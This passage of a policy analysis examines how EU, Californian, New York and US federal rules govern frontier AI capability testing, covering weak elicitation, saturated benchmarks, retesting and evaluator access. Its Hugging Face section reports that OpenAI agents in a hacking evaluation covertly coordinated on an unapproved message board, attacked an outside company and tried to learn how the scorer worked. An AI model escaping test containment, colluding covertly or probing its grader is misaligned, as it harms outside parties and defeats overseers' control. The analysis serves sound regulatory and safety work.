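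The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would go much further. It would make developers hand over their models to the Department of Energy for testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

| Text and status | Who is covered | What it requires of tests | What follows from a bad result |
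|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (law) | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Standardised, state-of-the-art evaluation with adversarial testing; elicitation not mentioned | The provider must mitigate the risk; the Commission can order a recall |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary way to comply) | Companies that sign | State-of-the-art evaluation and elicitation; normally outside evaluators | No release until the developer finds the risk acceptable |
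| California SB 53 (law) | Mainly developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Whatever the developer's framework promises; a published summary | Whatever the framework promises; up to $1 million for each violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (law, effective 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California, with the framework "in detail" | As in California, but up to $3 million for repeated violations |
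| US cyber-testing framework, August 2026 (voluntary) | Developers that choose to take part | Tests of hacking ability before wide release | No legal penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (**bill, not law**) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Government attacks at least as strong as those expected from real users | No automatic ban; at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part |

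The bill in the last row would apparently let a developer release a model that did badly in testing. It would prohibit release unless the developer complies with the programme, but complying means submitting to the tests and handing over the necessary material. A developer whose model did badly would get a formal risk report.

### Who decides what "state of the art" means?

A clause like "state of the art" requires different testing as the field advances, even if the law's text stays the same. A tester in early 2025 could reasonably have stopped at a few hundred thousand tokens per hacking task. After the AI Security Institute showed that models kept improving up to 50 million tokens, the same clause required testers to use more tokens, or at least to give a good reason for not doing so.

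The Code defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at the time. A duty to follow best practice would therefore let the industry set its own standard. If every company relied on the same saturated virology quiz, the quiz would be best practice. Under the stricter standard, a developer has to do better than its competitors once research has produced better methods than theirs.

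The clause requires only the best available test, which may not be good enough, and no definition can fix that. If every existing test of a dangerous skill is saturated, a developer can run the best of them, learn almost nothing and still have used the state of the art. The Code addresses this only at the next step, when the developer must account for the test's limitations in deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

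It is also unclear whether "state of the art" means the best published method or the best that a well-funded company could put together. For example, OpenAI built a hacking test for its own use from recent flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. A competitor can hardly be at fault for not running a test it has never seen, but it could build something similar.

The developer answers these questions first. The Code requires it to record why it chose its methods and to show that record on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can disagree, and a court may make the final decision. But officials can object to an outdated harness only if they know a better one exists. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter warned that scanning the frontier for such developments was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, whose staff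 were capable but too few and always facing urgent deadlines. They recommended a foresight unit and 100 people for the AI safety unit.

Outside bodies can help regulators judge whether a company's testing is adequate. On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a post called "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development". The institute has no regulation to enforce, and its publications don't bind companies under European law. But an EU official could cite such a document as evidence of what competent testers now do, and a company that did much less would have to explain why.

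Article 55 requires protocols that are both standardised and up to date. These requirements conflict because standardising a protocol takes time, and the field advances in the meantime. The conflict will grow once an official European standard covers these evaluations, because companies that follow it will be presumed to comply. If the standard names particular tests, a developer could rely on that presumption even as the tests go out of date.

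Schuett and colleagues preferred a principle to detailed rules only if regulators watch closely and build up expertise. Europe has written down a good principle but is still short of the expertise. California has met the conditions less well, because it lets the company write the rule and gives the state no say over the rule's quality. Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach, which they call "trust but verify", as a way of producing evidence for better laws later. That is a reasonable aim for a first law, but a published summary of a weak test provides little evidence, so California will need people who can judge whether a test was weak.

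Developers also have a fair argument for detailed rules. A company that tested carefully in March may learn in September that officials think the state of the art had already changed in February. A named test with a fixed score would prevent this and hold its competitors to the same standard. Rules can also be specific about effort without naming a test, as the Code is when it gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. But this is only an example, so a developer that allows ten days, the time METR had for Claude Opus 5.5, can argue that its case is different.

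The wording matters most in awkward cases. In each of the six below, the developer sells its model in Europe and California, has signed the Code, and uses the test of 100 laboratory tasks with a threshold of 50. The results would be almost the same under New York's amended law as under California's.

### Case 1: a benchmark that every model maxes out

Suppose every current model solves at least 95 of the 100 tasks. The developer runs only this test, then reports that its new model is no more dangerous than those already on sale.

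The Code requires signatories to include open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of what a model can do. A fixed list of tasks can't replace it, even if the list isn't saturated. A developer that runs only such a list and does no adversarial testing also fails to meet Article 55, which requires adversarial testing.

The developer might avoid more of its duties by using an exemption. The Code sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. For example, the developer can skip the outside evaluators and the published summary of its report. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on light-weight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. Once a benchmark is saturated, almost any new model will meet that condition on it.

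The exemption also requires that the benchmarks be state of the art, that the developer allow for measurement error, and that it know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. An attentive official should therefore reject the claim. The exemption is still the part of the Code most exposed to saturation, because it accepts equal benchmark scores as evidence of safety. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, unless there is some other reason to think its risk unacceptable.

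In California, whether a test satisfies the legal duty depends on the developer's own framework. If the framework names a saturated benchmark, the developer complies by running it. Switching to a harder test without updating the framework might even be a violation.

### Case 2: one prompt and no tools

Now suppose the tasks are still hard, but the developer gives the model only one plain prompt per task, with no search engine or notes. The model solves 30 tasks, while novices using a free public harness could get it to solve 55.

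This is the clearest breach of the Code among the six. The developer's own risk scenario involves novices, and the testers have not matched them. If the product comes with web search, they haven't matched its ordinary use either. The Code allows less advanced methods only where they can conclusively rule out the risk, which might excuse a quick test of a very weak model but not this test.

There is more room for argument about how much effort would have been enough. The developer writes the risk scenarios, so it has a large say in whose skills its testers must match. For the theft of a model's parameters, the Code describes the attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it has no such description for elicitation. A developer could choose a low-skilled misuse actor and stop early, citing the Code's principle that effort should be proportionate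 to risk. The better reading is that matching the actor is a minimum and that state-of-the-art elicitation is required in any case, since the appendix says "at least" for both.

SB 53 contains nothing about elicitation. Unless the developer commits in its framework to using a harness or making a certain number of attempts, testing with one prompt satisfies the law, and the published summary doesn't have to disclose how little the testers did. New York's original act would have addressed such minimal testing through its questions about added computing power and other software.

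### Case 3: refusals counted as inability

The model solves 30 tasks and declines the other 70 on safety grounds, and the developer reports that it failed them.

Under the Code, the evaluation team needs access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, and enough engineering support to spot refusals that make a capability score too low. The developer's report to the AI Office must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is fully elicited, which a developer can't do after testing only the version that refuses.

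The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. If 70 of 100 answers are refusals, the chance that five samples include none of them is only about one in 500, so even an official in a hurry would probably notice the problem. If ten are refusals, that chance rises to 58%. Ten missing answers could greatly affect the score of a model that had solved 45, and to find them the official would have to use the power to ask for more samples.

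California has no rule on how developers should count a model's refusals in test results, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Saying "the model cannot do these tasks" is misleading if the model refused to try them. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might have qualified for that exception in 2023, but such a claim would be hard to believe today because testing without refusals is now an established method.

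### Case 4: the tested version is not the released version

Developers often test a model before they have finished it. The test score might come from a version three weeks older than the released product, which has since had more training and been given a web browser.

The Code deals fairly well with changes that can undermine an earlier assessment. It lists further training, new tools and more computing power when the model runs as examples. If a developer deliberately changes a released model in a way that requires a new report, it has to finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. Before first releasing a model, it has to assess all the versions that contribute to the risk, including the most advanced one.

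However, the developer doesn't have to repeat every test and may reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". Reuse is sensible after correcting a spelling mistake in the model's instructions, but not after giving the model a new browser. Many changes fall between these two, and engineers would disagree about whether they are minor or need testing. The developer makes the initial decision.

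California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model and lets the developer describe in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. For a new model, the law requires summaries of risk assessments "from the frontier model", which suggests the version on sale. But a developer could argue that an earlier version is the same model, and the law's definitions don't clearly settle whether it is.

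### Case 5: an inconclusive test, then release with safeguards

Suppose the developer tests thoroughly and the model solves 47 tasks. The developer can't rule out the danger, so it releases the model with added filters and monitoring, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

All the texts allow a developer to add safeguards and release the model when testing hasn't shown that the risk is acceptable. This need not be compliance in name only, because the test affected the decision. Under the Code, a developer who doesn't find the risk acceptable must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead. The more its decision relies on those safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them, including against people who try to remove them. A developer that tests its filters with only 100 polite requests is still complying in name only, because it hasn't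 tested them against such attempts.

The Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Each signatory writes its own criteria, justifies them and decides whether the model meets them. It must define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one the model has not reached. This is difficult for a company that has run out of useful tests. Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees for Claude Opus 4.6, but such a survey probably would not satisfy the Code by itself. The Code mentions expert interviews and panels, but as background information to be gathered alongside model evaluations.

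In California, a developer that can't clear a model has to add whatever safeguards its own framework prescribes. The developer can rewrite an inconvenient framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's original ban on unreasonable risk would have let the attorney general challenge the release itself. Under the amended text, as in California, the dispute would mostly be about whether the company kept its own promises.

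### Case 6: a stronger harness two months later

Suppose a developer tests its model carefully, using the best available harness. The model solves 30 tasks, and the developer releases it in March. In May, someone else publishes a harness that enables the same model to solve 55.

The March test is still compliant, but the Code requires the developer to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer holds. One example it lists is a material improvement in evaluation methods. The developer must update the report within a "reasonable" time of finding out, and can't wait for the six-monthly update required for a company's most capable models. In principle, the March decision should also have included a margin for later improvements, but a margin of 20 tasks could easily have seemed generous.

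A developer that hosts the model can then tighten the filters or withdraw it until the risk is acceptable again. A developer that releases open weights has the same duty to reassess, but it can't change or recall the copies people have already downloaded. The Code partly addresses this before release by requiring safeguards that suit the way the developer distributes the model and withstand attempts to retrain it. It also suggests keeping the parameters private at first. The developer therefore has to decide whether the risk is acceptable before releasing the weights, with a margin large enough to allow for harnesses that don't exist yet. The Code also defines monitoring as lasting until the developer stops making the model available. Read literally, this means that a developer that withdrew a dangerous open-weight model in May would no longer have to monitor it, although people would still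 be using the copies.

SB 53 requires a new report when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, and the stranger's harness is neither. The developer must review its framework at least once a year, but that review covers the company's procedures and does not require the company to test the March model again.

### The Hugging Face incident: harm during the test

All six cases rest on the assumption that the danger starts when customers get the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

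A law that required good tests before release would not have prevented this, because the harm arose from the test itself. Better elicitation can make such accidents more likely. To find the worst a model can do, testers will switch off refusals and allow many attempts and long runs. If the test environment is poorly contained, these steps also make it easier for a capable model to attack systems outside it.

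California's law applies to testing only in limited ways. Letting outsiders use a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so the company doesn't have to publish a report. The company's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its controls, but "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Companies must report smaller incidents only in a few situations. The most relevant is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception is exempt if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A company could argue that a hacking evaluation is meant to elicit attacks and evasion. The better argument is that nobody designed this one to produce a secret message board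 or an attack on an outside business, but someone would still have to show that the agents deceived their developer.

New York's original act would probably have covered the incident. It required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, and this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment adopted California's narrower definition.

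The Code applies earlier, because signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including development. They also commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Code requires sandboxes around models, but mainly to stop a model from stealing its own parameters. Only the general duty to keep risks acceptable covers the protection of outside companies.

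Even here, it is open to dispute whether the duty applies. Article 55 covers risks that stem from developing a model, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Where the Code and the Act define a term differently, the Act prevails. On a strict reading, the duty therefore does not yet cover an unreleased model in a test. On another reading, which fits the article's purpose much better, a provider that intends to sell a model must control the risks of building it. The Commission could not enforce either reading at the time of the attack because its powers began about three weeks later.

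The federal framework of August 2026 is also tied to release. It covers pre-release tests of hacking ability, under an order the president signed on 2 June, more than a month before the attack. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also tie its ban to deployment, and Biometric Update notes that it includes no standing system for reporting incidents. Daniel Ho of Stanford told lawmakers that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", and urged them to add such reporting so that governments learn when things go wrong. To cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack, the reporting would have to begin during testing.

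## How can a testing requirement keep its meaning as methods change?

A developer can meet many testing requirements by giving a model one plain prompt or by running a benchmark on which every current model scores near the maximum. This is usually because the rule doesn't say how hard the developer must try to elicit the model's capabilities, what to report, when a result expires, or what follows from a bad one. Drafters can add any of these terms, but each has drawbacks and some create new problems.

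### A standard method of elicitation

A written method is the obvious fix for weak elicitation. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators one. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to split their tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the total for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the result they report. Without the split, they may end up with a prompt that suits the tasks they tuned it on but works worse on others. *Best Practice* also advises them to record every setting they tried and their reasons for dropping any.

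With the 100 laboratory tasks, this might mean four for exploring, 72 for tuning and 24 for the reported result. A model that solves seven of the 24 scores 29%, close to the 30% it scored on all 100. But the 95% interval is now 13% to 51%, so the developer can no longer exclude the 50% threshold. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a developer could write more tasks. For a danger test, an easier option is to skip the split and report the best tuned score on all 100 tasks. Tuning on the test tasks inflates the score, but a developer who wants to show that a model is weak can accept an overestimate.

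The network's advice also helps evaluators choose between a neutral harness and a tailored one. They should mark every model's answers the same way, but to find out what a model can do, they should fit the prompt and settings to that model.

The document's main weakness is its narrow scope. It covers tests that a program or another model can grade. It leaves out evaluations of agents, safeguards and propensities, as well as uplift studies, and these supplied much of the evidence behind the release decisions of 2026. For agents, it refers evaluators to other guides, including the one it builds on, AI 800-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

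AISI's checklist covers harnesses and tools. Its steps include setting a baseline, running a pilot study and reporting failed methods as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms. This is sensible, but such norms are hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether testers ran a pilot study but not whether they had good ideas. A rule that cites a checklist therefore also needs a condition on results. The rule could require testers to continue until more effort stops raising the score, or until they have spent as much as the relevant user could afford.

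### Reporting the effort behind a score

If drafters can't prescribe the right amount of testing effort, they can at least require developers to disclose how much they made. Developers would publish each score with the model version, harness, token budget, number of attempts, reasoning setting, treatment of refusals and active safeguards. This would take little extra work, since competent testers already log all of this information.

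Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, also propose that developers label each score as a lower bound, so that nobody mistakes it for a ceiling, and that evaluators report the harness's contribution separately. In their experiment, a very small model inside a hand-built pipeline found all nine flaws the researchers had planted in a program. Without the hand-built parts, the model could not trigger a crash with any of them. Someone who saw only the first result would credit the model with the pipeline's work.

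Full disclosure carries some risk, because transcripts can contain details about pathogens and a strong harness is useful to attackers. Developers could publish the settings and show the rest to regulators and evaluators in confidence. Disclosure also doesn't make developers test more thoroughly. A company can fully disclose a test that used one prompt and no tools, and the result will still be nearly worthless. But disclosure lets readers discount that result, and it lets a regulator ask why a competitor used a hundred times the budget.

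### Margins and retesting

Even good testers need a safety margin, and its size depends on how long the result has to last. The model that solved 30 tasks has 20 to spare. Luck and similar tasks could use up 12 of them, since the upper end of its interval is about 42%. If published harnesses and prompts then add three tasks a month (an invented figure), the calculation looks like this:

| | Retest after six months | Retest after two months |
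|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 30 | 30 |
| Allowance for luck and similar tasks | 12 | 12 |
| Allowance for better methods | 18 | 6 |
| Highest plausible score | 60 | 48 |

With a threshold of 50, the same model passes if its result must stay valid for two months but fails if it must stay valid for six. A shorter validity period lets a developer release models closer to the threshold but requires more frequent testing. AISI hopes that elicitation experiments can forecast future ability using few resources, which would give the monthly figure some basis.

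Methods improve unevenly, not by three tasks a month. They may stay the same for a while and then jump, as when a better harness raises the model's score from 30 tasks to 55. If such a jump adds 25 tasks at any score, a margin that covers both the jump and bad luck would allow a model to solve no more than 16 tasks in the original test, or about 12 if the tasks resemble one another. Requiring that margin for every model would put strong safeguards on many harmless ones. If the developer can still restrict a model, a smaller margin and a duty to retest after a jump seem more proportionate.

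Retesting therefore needs both a fixed date and a trigger for unexpected events. Some companies have promised one or both, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The South Korean company Naver committed to testing every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft promised a new evaluation at least every six months, expressly to account for better fine-tuning and tools. A bad retest might still change nothing without a procedure for acting on it. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for evaluation to continue after release and for a defined procedure to restrict or pause a dangerous model.

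A large company could afford to retest its models regularly. At AISI's price of about $10 for a long hacking run, retesting ten models quarterly on 100 tasks would cost $40,000 a year with one attempt per task and $4 million with 100. The company could save much of that by starting with its strongest model, since the older ones are unlikely to overtake it with the same harness. Someone also has to identify the new methods. A public institute could publish a quarterly list of those that raise scores, so that no company could claim it didn't know about them.

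### When to retire a test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators of frontier models to check whether a benchmark is saturated, but doesn't say when to drop it. For a test of dangerous capabilities, waiting until saturation is too late. Suppose a model fails such a test if it solves 50 or more tasks, and the test is saturated at 95. If a new model comes out every two months and each solves ten more tasks than the last, models reach 50 about nine months before they reach 95. During those nine months, every new model fails even though the test isn't saturated.

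A useful retirement rule would require developers to start replacing a test early enough to finish before their models reach the threshold. If a replacement takes eight months to write and check, four more models will appear before it is ready. The developer would therefore have to commission the new test when its best model solves only ten tasks, while the old test still looks hard. Few companies will want to pay for a replacement that early, which is a reason for the rule to require it.

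The old test can still serve as a quick screen, because failing an easy test remains good evidence that a model is weak. Developers should also run both the old test and its replacement on at least one model, so that others can compare the scores. A company that is free to retire tests has a reason to retire the ones its models do badly on, so this overlap matters, and an outside body should have to approve the change. If nobody can write a harder test, the developer can't rule out the danger by testing and has to treat the model as dangerous.

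### Levels of access for outside evaluators

A rule that calls for "appropriate" access could name a level instead. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, written reasoning, a version without refusals, filters switched off | The model's standing instructions and tools, sensitive topics in the training data, the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
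| AL2 | Further training on the evaluators' own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each word | A detailed account of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | The model's internal signals, further training by methods the evaluators design | Full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, when release depends on the result |

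Charnock and colleagues think that the levels correspond to the European code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative", and that companies could offer AL2 now. AL2 would let evaluators use fine-tuning, which was the most reliable way to unlock hidden abilities in the password experiments. Even AL1 would give evaluators more time than the ten business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

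Giving evaluators more access takes up the company's staff time and could expose its secrets. Evaluators who learn how to get past the filters could misuse that knowledge or let it reach someone who would. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the company's own servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire, and naming one contact person for them. During a long access period, such as 20 business days, the developer may also change the model so much that the evaluators have tested something other than the released product.

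Evaluators also need to be independent. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, is concerned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they judge. In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws in response to such worries. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence. The governor also asked experts to advise on whether companies should have to let evaluators work inside them. Registration helps, but the company would still choose and pay its auditor. Paying evaluators from a common fund and having the regulator assign them would do more to reduce the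 pressure to please the company.

Independent evaluators are useful only if they can finish their evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore ensure testing only when CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time. Barring release until the evaluation was complete would protect the public better, but an understaffed agency could then delay harmless products for months.

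### Declare the assumptions, or stop

All these remedies improve the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would regulate the inference from it. Developers would have to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them, leaving out anything that would alert criminals to a new danger, and outside experts would review the justifications. The proposal lists three assumptions about existing models and seven about future ones:

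| Assumption | Can developers justify it, in Barnett and Thiergart's view? |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| The developer has considered every relevant way to cause harm | Perhaps for misuse by people; much harder for a model acting on its own |
| A model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous task | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for a model acting on its own |
| Testers drew out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps for misuse, if testers have better access than the public; unclear how for a model acting on its own |
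| **Future models** | |
| The developer has considered every way the next models could cause harm | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for models acting on their own |
| The test tasks measure the early abilities that serve as a warning | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| The dangerous ability can't appear without those early abilities | Not rigorously at present |
| Testers drew out the early abilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
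| Enough training separates the warning from the danger for testers to catch it | Not robustly |
| The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers have to report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | No track record yet |

Regulators could then halt development and certain deployments if evaluations show a sufficiently high probability that a system is dangerous, or that future systems will be dangerous before the developer has adequate security. They could also do so if the developer supplies no list of assumptions or reviewers find the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability". Under their proposal, evaluations would continue even where the assumptions fail, but nobody could cite the results as evidence of safety.

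Developers say they can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. If a regulator applied the rule strictly today, frontier development would stop. For a regulator to be 95% sure of ten independent assumptions together, each would have to be 99.5% certain, and nobody is that sure of a forecast without a track record. A legislature would more likely repeal the rule than let it halt the whole industry, even if supporters argued that the rule should stop unsafe development. Otherwise, reviewers would probably learn to accept weak justifications, and the declaration would become a formality.

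The objection applies less to release than to development. A decision to release an existing model to the public depends mainly on the three assumptions about existing models, and Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three for misuse. Legislators could therefore require the declaration and the outside review now, with a milder penalty. A developer that couldn't justify an assumption would not be allowed to use the test to avoid safeguards. This wouldn't address all of Barnett and Thiergart's concerns, because filters on a public product don't help if somebody steals the model or if it breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

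### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer has to argue from evidence that the risk is acceptable, which takes more than listing assumptions. Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A developer whose model solves 47 of the 100 tasks can't convincingly argue that the ability is missing, but it can argue that its filters and monitoring are strong enough. A requirement to present a safety case therefore keeps its meaning when any one test saturates, but the developer then has to rely on tests of safeguards, which have their own weaknesses.

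The developer writes the case and wants the release, so the case is likely to read as advocacy. Barnett and Thiergart's list would give reviewers specific claims to challenge. By December 2025, companies had made little progress on either the case or the list. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk below a stated level. Only Google DeepMind explicitly acknowledged that its arguments against loss of control depended on assumptions, and it did not say which assumptions each safeguard needed.

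Regulators could also require a safety case before a large training run, to cover harm during development. But the developer would have no finished model to test at that point, so the case would have to rest on forecasts, where the assumptions are weakest, or on evidence that the developer can contain and secure whatever it trains.

### Who answers for a stranger's harness?

A developer can test a model in good faith and still miss what someone else's harness will enable it to do two months later. Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do, which is often the person who builds the harness. European law already assigns responsibility based on control in other areas. For example, a manufacturer that builds free software into a product is responsible for the security of the whole product. But the AI Act's roles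 don't clearly include someone who only builds a harness. Under Commission guidance, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness uses no training compute.

The duty that Riegler and colleagues propose would bind evaluators, companies that build products on a model, and others who report or rely on capability figures. They admit it wouldn't bind criminals, so they still see a need for restrictions on dangerous models. They also concede that their argument strengthens the case for such restrictions, because limiting access is a rational precaution if a developer can't know what others will get a model to do.

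For a hosted model, most of the testing duty should stay with the developer, which can see how customers use the model and test new harnesses on it. A business that adds powerful tools to the model should test the combination, because the developer may never see it. With open weights, the developer has to do this work before release, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A legal duty makes little sense for a hobbyist who posts a free harness, because regulators could hardly enforce it and the threat of it might discourage people from sharing useful warnings publicly.

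### What companies have promised, and what California can enforce

In California a company's published framework is the main thing the state can hold it to, so gaps in the frameworks are gaps in the law. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks in December 2025. The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. These are the results that bear most on elicitation and retesting:

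| Commitment | Best scores | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches realistic attackers | OpenAI 90%; Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| Regular retesting | Anthropic 100%; Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or less |
| Allowance for later training and tools | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 10% or less |
| Outside review of test plans | None above 25% | |
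| Outside replication of tests | Anthropic 50%; OpenAI 25% | |
| No interference with outside reports | None | All 12 companies at 0% |

The scores rate companies' written frameworks, and a company may test more carefully than its framework requires. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the scoring. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every point would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies choosing not to make commitments that others already have.

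Scott Singer and colleagues argue in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) that California's first choices in applying SB 53 will shape how it manages risks for years, including how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the law covers and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want the state to build up its evaluators, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. More detailed frameworks would also make compliance easier to verify, because an auditor can check a promise to use 10 million tokens per task but can do very little with a promise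 of "appropriate testing".

### One vague duty, rewritten

A typical vague duty might read: "Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must carry out appropriate testing for severe risks." For one risk, a drafter could replace it with this:

1. **Purpose.** The developer must show that a novice with public tools can't get expert-level help from the model in making a pathogen. An inconclusive result doesn't show this.
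2. **Effort.** Testers must use a version without refusals and the best public harnesses. They must raise the budget and the number of attempts until the score stops rising or they reach what such a novice could afford. Outside evaluators, whom the regulator assigns, must have AL2 access for at least 20 business days. Testers must keep the model away from outside systems.
3. **Evidence.** The developer must report the score with its interval, the harness, the budget, every method tried and the score of a model known to have the ability. It must state and justify its assumptions, and outside experts must review them.
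4. **Retesting.** The result lapses after two months. It lapses sooner if the developer changes the system in a way that could raise the score, or if a new public method adds five or more tasks.
5. **Consequence.** If the highest plausible score reaches the threshold, or the reviewers reject an assumption, the developer must not release the model without safeguards that skilled attackers have tested. If the model is already on sale, the developer must add them within ten days or withdraw it. Before releasing open weights, the developer must also retrain the model as an attacker would, and must allow for better methods over several years instead of two months.

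The model that solved 30 tasks could pass, with a highest plausible score of 48. If a third party's harness later raised its score to 55, a developer that hosts the model would have ten days to act. A developer that used a saturated quiz would fail immediately because its model would exceed the threshold.

The numbers in this version are guesses, and some will soon be wrong. Officials could keep them in a schedule that is easy to change, although a government friendlier to developers could use the same power to loosen them. The rule also covers only one harm, so drafters would need another rule for hacking and couldn't write one for a danger that nobody has thought of. Fine-tuning makes it harder for a model to hide an ability but doesn't rule it out. The rule would also need many skilled evaluators every two months for every model on sale. Where the regulator can't find them, the developer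 will go back to evaluating its own model.
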